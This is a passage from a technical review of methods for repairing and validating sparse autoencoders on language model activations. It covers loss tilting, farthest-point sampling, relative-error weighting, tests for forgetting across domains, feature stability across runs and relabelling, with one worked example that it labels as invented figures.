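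Muhamed and colleagues conclude that tilted features are better for detecting rare concepts and ordinary features are better for precise control. They suggest labelling the features that respond to rare concepts during training and raising an alarm when one of them fires strongly later, but they did not test such an alarm. In their practical experiment with biographies, they used SAEs trained on the average loss. They also do not report the worst-case error of the physics fine-tunes, which a large tilt is meant to reduce. No later paper on arXiv appears to repeat either experiment, so the case for tilting SAEs still depends on one study from 2024.

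### Training on unusual activations

A related approach changes which activations the SAE is trained on and leaves the loss unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point selection, which builds a training set by repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already chosen. Random selection keeps common activations common, while farthest-point selection takes few points from crowded regions and many from sparse ones. It therefore oversamples unusual activations, regardless of how well the SAE reconstructs them.

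The researchers streamed general web text through three language models and kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations in each buffer, for totals of 5, 25 or 50 million tokens. Activations with large norms are often far from all the others, so this selection favoured them.

| Language model | Increase in mean norm, 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.8% | 22.7% | 18.9% |
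| Qwen3-8B | 33.8% | 21.4% | 16.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 23.7% | 15.5% | 11.9% |

The more selective the method was, the more it favoured activations with large norms, even though the researchers had already removed start-of-text tokens and every activation whose norm was more than ten times the reference norm. Without this filtering, the tokens with the largest norms would probably have been among the first it selected.

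Farthest-point selection made reconstruction of ordinary text worse. For a standard Gemma-2-2B SAE trained on 5 million tokens, loss recovered was 0.985 with farthest-point selection and 0.993 with random selection, so the share of loss not recovered was about twice as large (1.5% versus 0.7%).

Farthest-point selection did better on automated interpretability in 79% of matched comparisons. The two SAEs in each comparison were matched on design, training settings and number of tokens, but not on L0. L0 differed greatly for BatchTopK SAEs, as these results for Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 features and 5 million tokens show.

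| Selection | k in training | L0 in testing | Loss recovered | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 80 | 0.979 | 0.815 |
| Farthest-point | 80 | 51 | 0.951 | 0.819 |
| Random | 160 | 159 | 0.985 | 0.758 |
| Farthest-point | 160 | 102 | 0.964 | 0.771 |

At equal k, farthest-point selection gives a slightly higher interpretability score, but sparser SAEs in this table score higher whichever selection method they use. The random-selection SAE with 80 active features does better on both measures than the farthest-point SAE with 102, so the apparent gain in interpretability here may come entirely from sparsity.

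The L0 is probably lower because a BatchTopK SAE uses a fixed threshold after training. Activations with large norms produce large feature values, so training on them sets the threshold high, and fewer features pass it on ordinary text.

Sparsity doesn't explain every gain in interpretability. Ghosh and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs, whose features form nested groups so that the smaller groups have to reconstruct the activation by themselves. With 65,536 features and 5 million tokens, farthest-point selection gave an interpretability score of 0.843 at an L0 of 100, and random selection gave 0.772 at an L0 of 80. The farthest-point SAE's features were easier to describe even though more of them were active at once, but it recovered slightly less of the loss (0.967 against 0.975).

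Farthest-point selection also made features less useful for interventions. One SAEBench test measures how well switching off 20 features removes a spurious correlation from a classifier. For the BatchTopK SAE with k = 80, this score fell from 0.352 to 0.243.

All these tests used general benchmarks, which measure oversampling's harm on typical text better than its benefit on rare text. A clear improvement on one unusual token in a thousand would hardly change any of the scores. Oversampling could therefore still work as a repair, but the comparison shows that choosing unusual activations by distance mostly means choosing ones with large norms.

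### Long activations can look hard

Weighting by error has a more severe version of the same problem. If an SAE leaves a share u of the squared length of an activation x unexplained, the squared error is u‖x‖². An activation ten times as long with the same u therefore has a hundred times the loss. In the invented batch below, distances are measured from the mean activation, and the sparsity penalty is left out.

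| Token | Squared length | Share unexplained | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| From a blind spot | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Long, well reconstructed | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| Long, reconstructed as well as the ordinary one | 100 | 20% | 20 |

By squared error, the long token that the SAE reconstructs best of all is harder than the one from the blind spot.

An average loss can tolerate a few tokens with very large errors. If a batch has 4,095 ordinary tokens and one with an error of 20, that one token accounts for 2.4% of the total loss. With a tilt of 1, it receives 99.999% of the weight, so every batch that contains such a token trains the SAE on almost nothing else. A tilted run on raw activations could therefore spend most of its steps on massive activations.

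The most direct remedy is to measure relative error, dividing each token's squared error by its squared distance from the mean activation. The four tokens then have losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.01 and 0.2, and the one from the blind spot has the highest. Delisle and Tan found that normalisation substantially reduced the distortion from massive activations in some public SAEs. Dividing all activations by one constant isn't enough, because it leaves the ratio between long and short tokens at a hundred to one.

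The training loss has to divide squared error by squared distance from the mean, just as the weights do. Otherwise a token whose activation vector is ten times as long as usual gets a modest weight but still has a gradient a hundred times as large, because its feature activations and its error are both ten times as large. For activations very close to the mean, the squared distance is tiny, so the relative error can be very large even when the actual error is negligible. Adding a small constant to the denominator, such as a tenth of the typical squared distance, limits this.

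An alternative for tokens that remain extreme is clipping, which counts any loss above a set maximum as equal to that maximum when computing the weights. Clipping the training loss itself gives every token above the maximum a gradient of zero, so the SAE stops learning from it. That may be right for massive activations but wrong for a blind spot. A filter on length alone has to be strict to be safe with a tilt. The one that Ghosh and colleagues used still admits tokens whose activation vectors are almost ten times as long as the reference, and these can have nearly a hundred times the loss.

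Another option is to cap the weights, which prevents a single outlier from controlling training, whatever made its loss high. For example, if no token in a batch of 4,096 can count for more than 20 times the average, then no token gets more than about 0.5% of the total weight, and at least 205 tokens contribute to each step.

With relative errors and a cap in place, t is easier to choose. Suppose the median token has a relative error of 0.25, the token at the 99th percentile has 0.60, and the second should count ten times as much as the first. Solving exp(0.35t) = 10 gives t ≈ 6.6, far below 500. It also makes sense to start with t = 0 and raise it slowly, since a new feature's error is a poor guide to which tokens are hard until the feature has had some training.

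### Noise that training cannot remove

Relative errors and caps do not solve the problem of garbled tokens, whose error training cannot lower. If these tokens are rare, they have little influence on training with an average loss. A tilted loss gives them more weight as training continues, because their losses stay high while others fall.

Suppose a batch has 97 ordinary tokens with a loss of 1, two tokens from a blind spot with a loss of 3, and one garbled token with a loss of 5. The table gives each group's total share of the weight.

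| Tilt t | Ordinary tokens | Blind-spot tokens | Garbled token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 5% | 7% |
| 1 | 58% | 9% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 99% |

A moderate tilt raises the blind spot's weight from 2% to 9%, but a strong one lowers it to 0.5%. In the limit, the loss equals the garbled token's loss, so improving reconstruction in the blind spot doesn't change it. A cap helps here too, but it can't distinguish tokens that are hard to learn from those that are impossible to learn.

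One could make that distinction by weighting each token according to how much its loss exceeds that of a reference SAE. If the reference SAE's losses are 0.8 on the ordinary tokens, 1 on the blind-spot tokens and 4.9 on the garbled token, the excesses are 0.2, 2 and 0.1. With t = 3, the two blind-spot tokens now get 82% of the weight and the garbled token gets 0.1%.

The reference SAE has to reconstruct the text in question well. A wider general SAE would be convenient but may fail on the same text, which would make the excess loss small where the repair is needed. An SAE fine-tuned on the domain with the ordinary loss is a better choice, though it requires a second training run. Nobody seems to have tested this for SAEs.

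Averaging the loss over each document before tilting takes less compute, but it changes which examples get the most weight. For example, suppose one 500-token document has a loss of 101 on one token and 1 on the rest, for an average of 1.2, while another has a loss of 2 on every token. Tilting over tokens favours the single bad token. Tilting over documents favours the second document, which the SAE reconstructs badly throughout, and this is usually what an investigator means by a blind spot. However, document averages hide a rare concept expressed in one or two tokens, so the choice depends on whether the failure affects whole texts or isolated words.

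Tilting works best when it is applied to the average loss over each whole dataset. In the earlier example with one feature and two datasets, retraining on whichever dataset was worse never settled. A tilted loss on the two averages would settle, for any positive t, on the halfway direction, which gives both datasets the same error. Even this result may not hold on new text. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) points out that low worst-case loss in training does not guarantee low worst-case loss in testing.

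A dictionary of fixed size can even out its errors only by reconstructing common text less well. Applying the weights to a residual SAE would partly avoid this problem. But its features would represent only the hard tokens, so if the weighting favoured long or garbled tokens, all of the features could end up representing those. The combination is untested, and a sensible first test would use relative errors and a small tilt.

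## Judging whether the repair worked

Four checks can help decide whether a fine-tuned, extended or reweighted SAE should replace the old one. Roughly in order of increasing effort, they are testing it on text from the repaired domain but a different source, testing it on text from outside the domain, searching again for the inputs with the highest error, and testing individual features. If a repair fails an early check, the later ones are rarely worth running. Nobody has validated the whole procedure, but published experiments support most of its parts.

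### Setting up the comparison

The comparison needs a control as well as the old and repaired SAEs. The control is the old SAE trained further on general text, for as many steps as the repair took, to rule out gains from extra training alone. For a residual SAE, the control adds the same number of new features but trains them on the general SAE's errors on web text.

All three SAEs should have the same L0 on each test set. When fine-tuning SAEs with a sparsity penalty, Karvonen kept L0 steady by lowering the penalty 0.1% whenever L0 was below the target and raising it 0.1% otherwise. This controls L0 only on the training text. On other text, one can multiply the thresholds of a JumpReLU or BatchTopK SAE by a common factor until L0 matches. Scores at the original thresholds are also worth recording, since people will use the SAE with those.

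Besides setting the acceptable loss on other text in advance, it helps to hold out some test documents until the end. Documents already used to choose the mixture, tilt and stopping point will make the repaired SAE look better than it is.

### The repaired domain in another form

The first test set should differ from the training text in both source and format. For a repair trained on medical textbooks, messages between patients and doctors would be a good choice. In the physics experiment, keyword search did reasonably well on research papers and badly on instructions. Testing on papers alone would not have revealed that weakness.

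The repair has failed this test if the SAE improves a lot on unseen documents from the training source but only a little on the new source. It has probably learned the layout and stock phrases of its training text, and the obvious remedy is to train on more varied text. Comparing gains in points of explained variance can mislead, because a source that the general SAE already reconstructs well has less room to improve. It is fairer to compare the share of unexplained variance that the repair removes from each source.

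Spliced loss belongs in this check as well, since EV can rise on the new source without the language model predicting it any better.

### General text and domains nobody repaired

Testing the retrained autoencoder on general web text shows whether it has forgotten what it used to reconstruct well. In the single-domain fine-tunes, forgetting lowered explained variance by 20 points or more. But an average over web text can miss new damage, just as it missed the inputs that the original autoencoder reconstructed poorly.

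In a typical failure, web text looks fine while one or two domains get clearly worse, so testing on perhaps ten separate domains is more informative than testing on web text alone. These should include domains closely related to the repaired one, such as pharmacology after a repair on chemistry, and some where the general SAE was already weak. A gain on a closely related domain is good evidence that the repair helps on new inputs.

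With ten domains, scores on a few will drop slightly by chance. In the SAE Boost experiments, a measurement that should have stayed the same varied by 0.003, so a drop of that size means little. Error bars should come from resampling whole documents, because errors on tokens in the same document tend to be correlated.

### A fresh search for the worst inputs

The panel contains only kinds of text that somebody thought to include. Running all three SAEs over a large corpus that none of them trained on, and ranking the documents by error separately for each SAE, can reveal problems with other kinds of text. As with reweighting, the error should be measured relative to the variance, with extreme-norm tokens removed.

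A drop in error on the documents that the old SAE reconstructed worst does not show that the repair worked, because their error would almost certainly drop even if the new SAE were no better. Some of these documents are hard for any SAE of this kind, while others had high error because of accidents in how the old SAE's dictionary turned out. Suppose difficulty and accident contribute equally to the variation in error, and a second SAE of the same quality has unrelated accidents. Documents whose error is 0.20 above average under the first SAE will then be only about 0.10 above average under the second. Ranking the documents separately for each SAE avoids this effect, which is called regression to the mean.

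One can compare the rankings by the upper quantiles of the error, such as the levels that the worst 10%, 1% and 0.1% of documents exceed, and by the kinds of text in the worst group. To identify those kinds, one can cluster the documents' embeddings and read a few documents from each cluster.

If the repaired domain is still common in the worst group, the repair reached only part of it. If another kind of text has replaced it, that text may already have had the next-highest error, or the repair may have raised its error. Comparing the same documents' errors under the old and new SAEs shows which happened. If the error was already high, the upper quantiles should fall, and the search has found the next kind of text to repair. If the repair raised the error, it has improved one kind of text by making another worse.

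### An example with invented figures

Suppose a team fine-tunes a general SAE on medical textbooks. The figures below are invented. Every SAE has an L0 of 50 on every test set, and the search covers 10,000 documents.

| Measurement | General SAE | Control | Repaired SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV, unseen textbook passages | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| EV, messages between patients and doctors | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
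| EV, general web text | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| EV, legal contracts | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Relative error that the worst 1% of documents exceed | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Medical documents among the worst 100 | 41 | 40 | 9 |
| Legal documents among the worst 100 | 6 | 6 | 38 |
| Probe accuracy on medical concepts, best feature | 76% | 76% | 83% |
| Probe accuracy on general concepts, best feature | 81% | 81% | 76% |
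| Probe accuracy on general concepts, all features | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Compared with the control, the repair removes 41% of the unexplained variance on textbooks and 21% on messages, so about half of the gain carries over to the new format. General web text loses 2 points, which many teams would accept.

The search results are less favourable. Medical documents have mostly left the worst group, but the lowest error in that group hasn't changed, because legal documents have taken their place. The drop in EV on contracts confirms that the autoencoder now reconstructs legal documents less well, and that they didn't just move up the list as medical documents left it. The number of legal documents in the worst group rose from 6 to 38 out of 100, which is far too large a rise to be chance, since a count near 40 has a standard error of about 5.

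A team that only studies medicine could still adopt this SAE, but a team that monitors a general chatbot should reject it and try again with legal text in the training data, or with a residual SAE. The probe results are another reason for caution, because the best single features for general concepts have become less accurate, even though all the features together have lost no accuracy.

### Reconstruction recovers but single features may not

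The pattern in those last two rows resembles a real result from Gupte and colleagues, who studied SAEs on language models that train repeatedly on their own output. They started from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and trained five generations of each. In each generation, the model produced about 5.1 million tokens without any prompt text, and the researchers trained it further on those tokens alone. They gave a control lineage the same amount of training on real text from the Pile. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

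They tested each generation with the original SAE frozen and with a copy fine-tuned on that generation's activations. They fine-tuned separately for each lineage, using three random seeds. For Pythia, they used BatchTopK SAEs of three widths and two other SAE designs, all at layer 8. For Gemma, they used JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 features at layers 5, 12 and 19. They report every result as damage, meaning how much worse the self-trained lineage scores than the control at the same generation. This comparison removes the effect of continued training itself.

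Their sparse probing covered 35 classification tasks, including professions, product reviews, languages and news topics. For each task, they trained probes on the best 1, 2 or 5 features and another probe on all the features.

Two further tests involve switching features off. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) turns the SHIFT procedure from the biographies experiment into a score. The score is the share of the accuracy lost to a misleading cue that returns when the experimenter switches off the features most tied to that cue. If the biased classifier is 62% accurate, a properly trained one is 92% accurate, and switching off the features raises the biased one to 80%, the score is 18/30, or 0.6. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the experimenter switches off the features tied to one class. The score is the drop in accuracy for that class minus the average drop for the other classes. Both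 tests add the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so poor reconstruction doesn't by itself lower the scores.

| Damage in the self-trained lineage | Original SAE, frozen | SAE fine-tuned on each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, EV and squared error | Grows with each generation | Mostly gone |
| Pythia, probes on 1, 2 or 5 features | Grows, most for a single feature | Remains |
| Pythia, probes on all features | Little or none | Little or none |
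| Pythia, SCR | Present for most numbers of features switched off | Not consistently removed |
| Gemma, EV and squared error | Small at layer 5, moderate at 12, large at 19 | Nearly gone |
| Gemma, probes on few features | Clearest at layer 12 | Much reduced |
| Gemma, SCR | Larger in deeper layers | Reduced but not always removed |

TPP showed no clear pattern in either model. L0 also drifted with the frozen SAEs. Fine-tuning removed most of that drift, leaving the most in Pythia's JumpReLU SAEs.

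Someone who looked only at EV would have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning had restored the SAE on Pythia, but would have been roughly right to conclude this for sparse probing on Gemma.

The cause of the loss on Pythia is less clear. Gupte and colleagues fine-tuned the SAE in both lineages, so any harm that fine-tuning does equally to both cancels out of the comparison. The remaining damage might come from how the SAE adapted or from the language model, whose own representation of these concepts may have become less tidy after five rounds of self-training. Training an SAE from scratch on the fifth generation would help to separate the two, but they didn't do this. They also trained each lineage only once, so their error bars cover the fine-tuning of the SAE but not the training of the language model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a recovered EV can coexist with worse features,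 but weak evidence that fine-tuning on a new domain makes features worse.

SAEs with similar spliced losses can also differ on feature tests. Karvonen compared SAEs trained on the combined loss from the start with SAEs that used it only in a short final fine-tune. Their spliced losses were similar, but those trained on it from the start did notably worse on several feature tests, including SCR and TPP.

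In work by Dugan and colleagues, SAEs for a fine-tuned version of their language model had much lower L0 and reconstruction error than SAEs for the base model, but the base model's SAEs were far better at detecting AI-written text. Because the two sets of SAEs were trained on different language models, some of that difference may come from the models rather than the SAEs.

### The rotation argument

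Gupte and colleagues use a linear autoencoder, the same one from which they derive the staleness penalty, to explain how reconstruction can recover even if the features do not. The autoencoder keeps k directions, which are the columns of W. It maps an activation h to the feature values z = Wᵀh and reconstructs it as WWᵀh.

Now rotate the directions within the space they span, by multiplying W by a k × k matrix Q with QQᵀ = I. The new dictionary is W′ = WQ, and

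W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Both dictionaries therefore reconstruct every activation identically, and no reconstruction score can tell them apart. The feature values do change, to z′ = Qᵀz. A linear probe that uses all of them loses nothing. If the old probe had weights a, a new one with weights Qᵀa gives

(Qᵀa)ᵀz′ = aᵀQQᵀz = aᵀz

which is the same output for every input. A probe on a single feature has no such guarantee. Suppose there are two features, the first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and the second varies independently. A rotation by 45° gives the following values.

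| Concept | Old feature 1 | Old feature 2 | New feature 1 | New feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Present | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Absent | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Absent | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Old feature 1 identifies the concept every time. If the four cases are equally common, the best rule that uses one new feature is right three times out of four, because a value of 0 occurs both with and without the concept. Subtracting new feature 2 from new feature 1 gives 1.41 when the concept is present and −1.41 when it is absent, so a probe on both new features also identifies the concept every time.

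This matches the results on Pythia. The mixed results on Gemma don't contradict the argument, which shows only that features can get worse while reconstruction stays the same, not that fine-tuning must cause a rotation.

### What sparsity changes

A real SAE can't rotate its features so freely, because its feature values can't be negative and only a few features can be active on each token. Suppose two concepts never occur together, so the old values are either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The old dictionary needs only one active feature per token. After the same rotation, (1, 0) becomes (0.71, −0.71), which needs two active features, one of them negative. An SAE restricted to one non-negative feature would lose half of the squared length. These constraints, which the linear model lacks, therefore favor the old directions.

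That reason weakens when concepts usually occur together, or when many of them share a few dimensions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from real SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same text in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to the feature's direction was at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

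These unstable features pointed in different directions from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space, which had fewer dimensions than the region of the stable features. The researchers reproduced the effect in an artificial test by placing 80 features in general position in 32 dimensions and 20 more in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, while features in the plane recurred with a probability of about 25%. A sparse dictionary seems to keep some of the freedom that the linear argument describes in crowded regions. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

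The amount of freedom depends on the SAE's design. With about 60 active features, the unstable share was 0.3% for a standard SAE with a sparsity penalty, 3.4% for JumpReLU and 9.8% for TopK. The standard SAE also reconstructed worst, with an EV of 0.83, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the other two.

Sparse codes can also split a concept across features in a way that linear codes can't. Fine-tuning might replace one feature for positive reviews with separate features for films, restaurants and books. Reconstruction would probably improve, and each new feature might be perfectly clear, but a probe restricted to one of them would miss most positive reviews. A drop in single-feature accuracy is therefore a reason to inspect the features, but doesn't prove that they have become muddled. Comparing probes on 1, 5 and 20 features helps, because accuracy should recover quickly as the number rises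 if the concept has been split into a few clear features.

### Whether the same features would appear again

If rerunning the same repair would produce different features, conclusions about any one of them are fragile. Ghosh and colleagues measured how this variation depends on the amount of training data by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million.

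They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature has an agreed counterpart if it has the same partner in both pairings. It is strictly matched if both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7 (an angle of less than about 45°). The table below shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with the last column averaged over several configurations.

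| Training tokens | Agreed counterpart | Strictly matched | Loss recovered, compared with 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 points lower |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 0.2 points lower |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 0.2 points lower |

Reconstruction is close to the reference from the start, but the features are still changing at 50 million tokens. The SAEs at 5 million tokens somewhat resemble the reference, since their paired decoder directions have an average cosine of 0.45, far above what random directions would give. Standard SAEs matched better at every budget, and their match rate rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

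The strict percentages depend heavily on the threshold. For a BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B trained on 50 million tokens, 18% of features match at a threshold of 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3. Two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different initial weights wouldn't match completely either, so the realistic ceiling is below 100%. Ghosh and colleagues don't measure it.

In two of the paper's three example pairs, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be an extraordinary coincidence unless both runs began from the same initial weights. If they did, runs with different initial weights would probably agree less. The paper also describes the number of training steps as fixed and each activation as used once. These can't both be true, because with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 steps and 500 million fill about 244,000. The low match at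 5 million tokens may therefore be due to short training as much as to little data.

All these SAEs were trained from scratch, so the figures are more relevant to features the repair adds than to those it inherits. A residual SAE is close to the experiment's conditions because it starts from random directions and may see only a few million tokens. A full fine-tune starts from a trained dictionary, and features that rarely fire on the new text hardly change, so the 2.2% doesn't mean that a fine-tune on 5 million tokens preserves or reproduces only 2.2% of its features. Heavily altered features in a full fine-tune fall between these two cases, and nobody has measured how well they recur.

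The direct test is to run the repair twice, with different random seeds and different samples of domain text, and compare only the features that are new or have changed. Including the rest would hide poor agreement among these features. For example, if 16,000 of 16,384 features hardly change in either run and only 10% of the other 384 appear in both, the overall match is still 98%.

Further training may not be enough to make every feature recur. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. A repair aims to add rare features, so it may well add more than the usual share of unstable ones.

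Explained variance (EV) won't reveal unstable features, since switching them off lowered EV much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. Automated interpretability scores won't reliably reveal them either. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could score highly even though few of their features recurred.

When a feature does not recur in a second run, that run's features may still encode the same information in a different way. A classifier that uses all the new features together could therefore work equally well after either run. But a claim about a single feature, such as "this feature detects requests for poison", requires that feature to reappear, or at least its label to hold up on new text.

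### Relabelling the features

A feature's label describes the inputs on which the feature fired when a person or a language model wrote the label. Fine-tuning can make the label wrong. Changes to the encoder weights can make the feature fire on different inputs, and changes to the decoder direction can alter the effect of switching the feature on or off. In a TopK or BatchTopK SAE, a feature can fire on different inputs even if its own weights stay the same, because the features it competes with have changed.

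Checking only the decoder directions can miss changes to the encoder. In Karvonen's fine-tunes on 15 million tokens, the decoder changed more than the encoder in three of four configurations, but the encoder changed more in the fourth, a standard SAE with about 16,000 features.

Ghosh and colleagues paired features from a standard SAE trained on 5 million tokens with features from the 500-million-token reference and had a language model describe each one. In a pair with an average cosine similarity between 0.8 and 1.0, both descriptions mentioned comparative adjectives and adverbs. In a pair between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics such as cancer and the other to mathematical expressions, code and lists. These are single examples from SAEs trained separately, so they can't establish a similarity cut-off for fine-tuning, but they are a good reason not to copy a label between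 features that are only moderately similar.

Relabelling every feature is often unnecessary. One can run the old and new SAEs on the same text, drawn from both the general corpus and the repaired domain, and compute the correlation between each feature's old and new activations. If this correlation and both cosine similarities are close to 1, the old label can probably stay. Any other feature needs a new label unless the old one predicts where the feature fires in the new SAE, tested on text that wasn't used to write that label.

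The domain text matters in this test even for features that fine-tuning did not change. Someone who saw a feature fire only on web pages about mobile phones might have labelled it "cell phones". If it also fires on "cell" in biology papers, the label was already too narrow, and that error would do the most harm in the repaired domain.

A residual SAE removes most of this work because only the new features need describing. An extended dictionary doesn't have this advantage if its old and new features compete for the same places.
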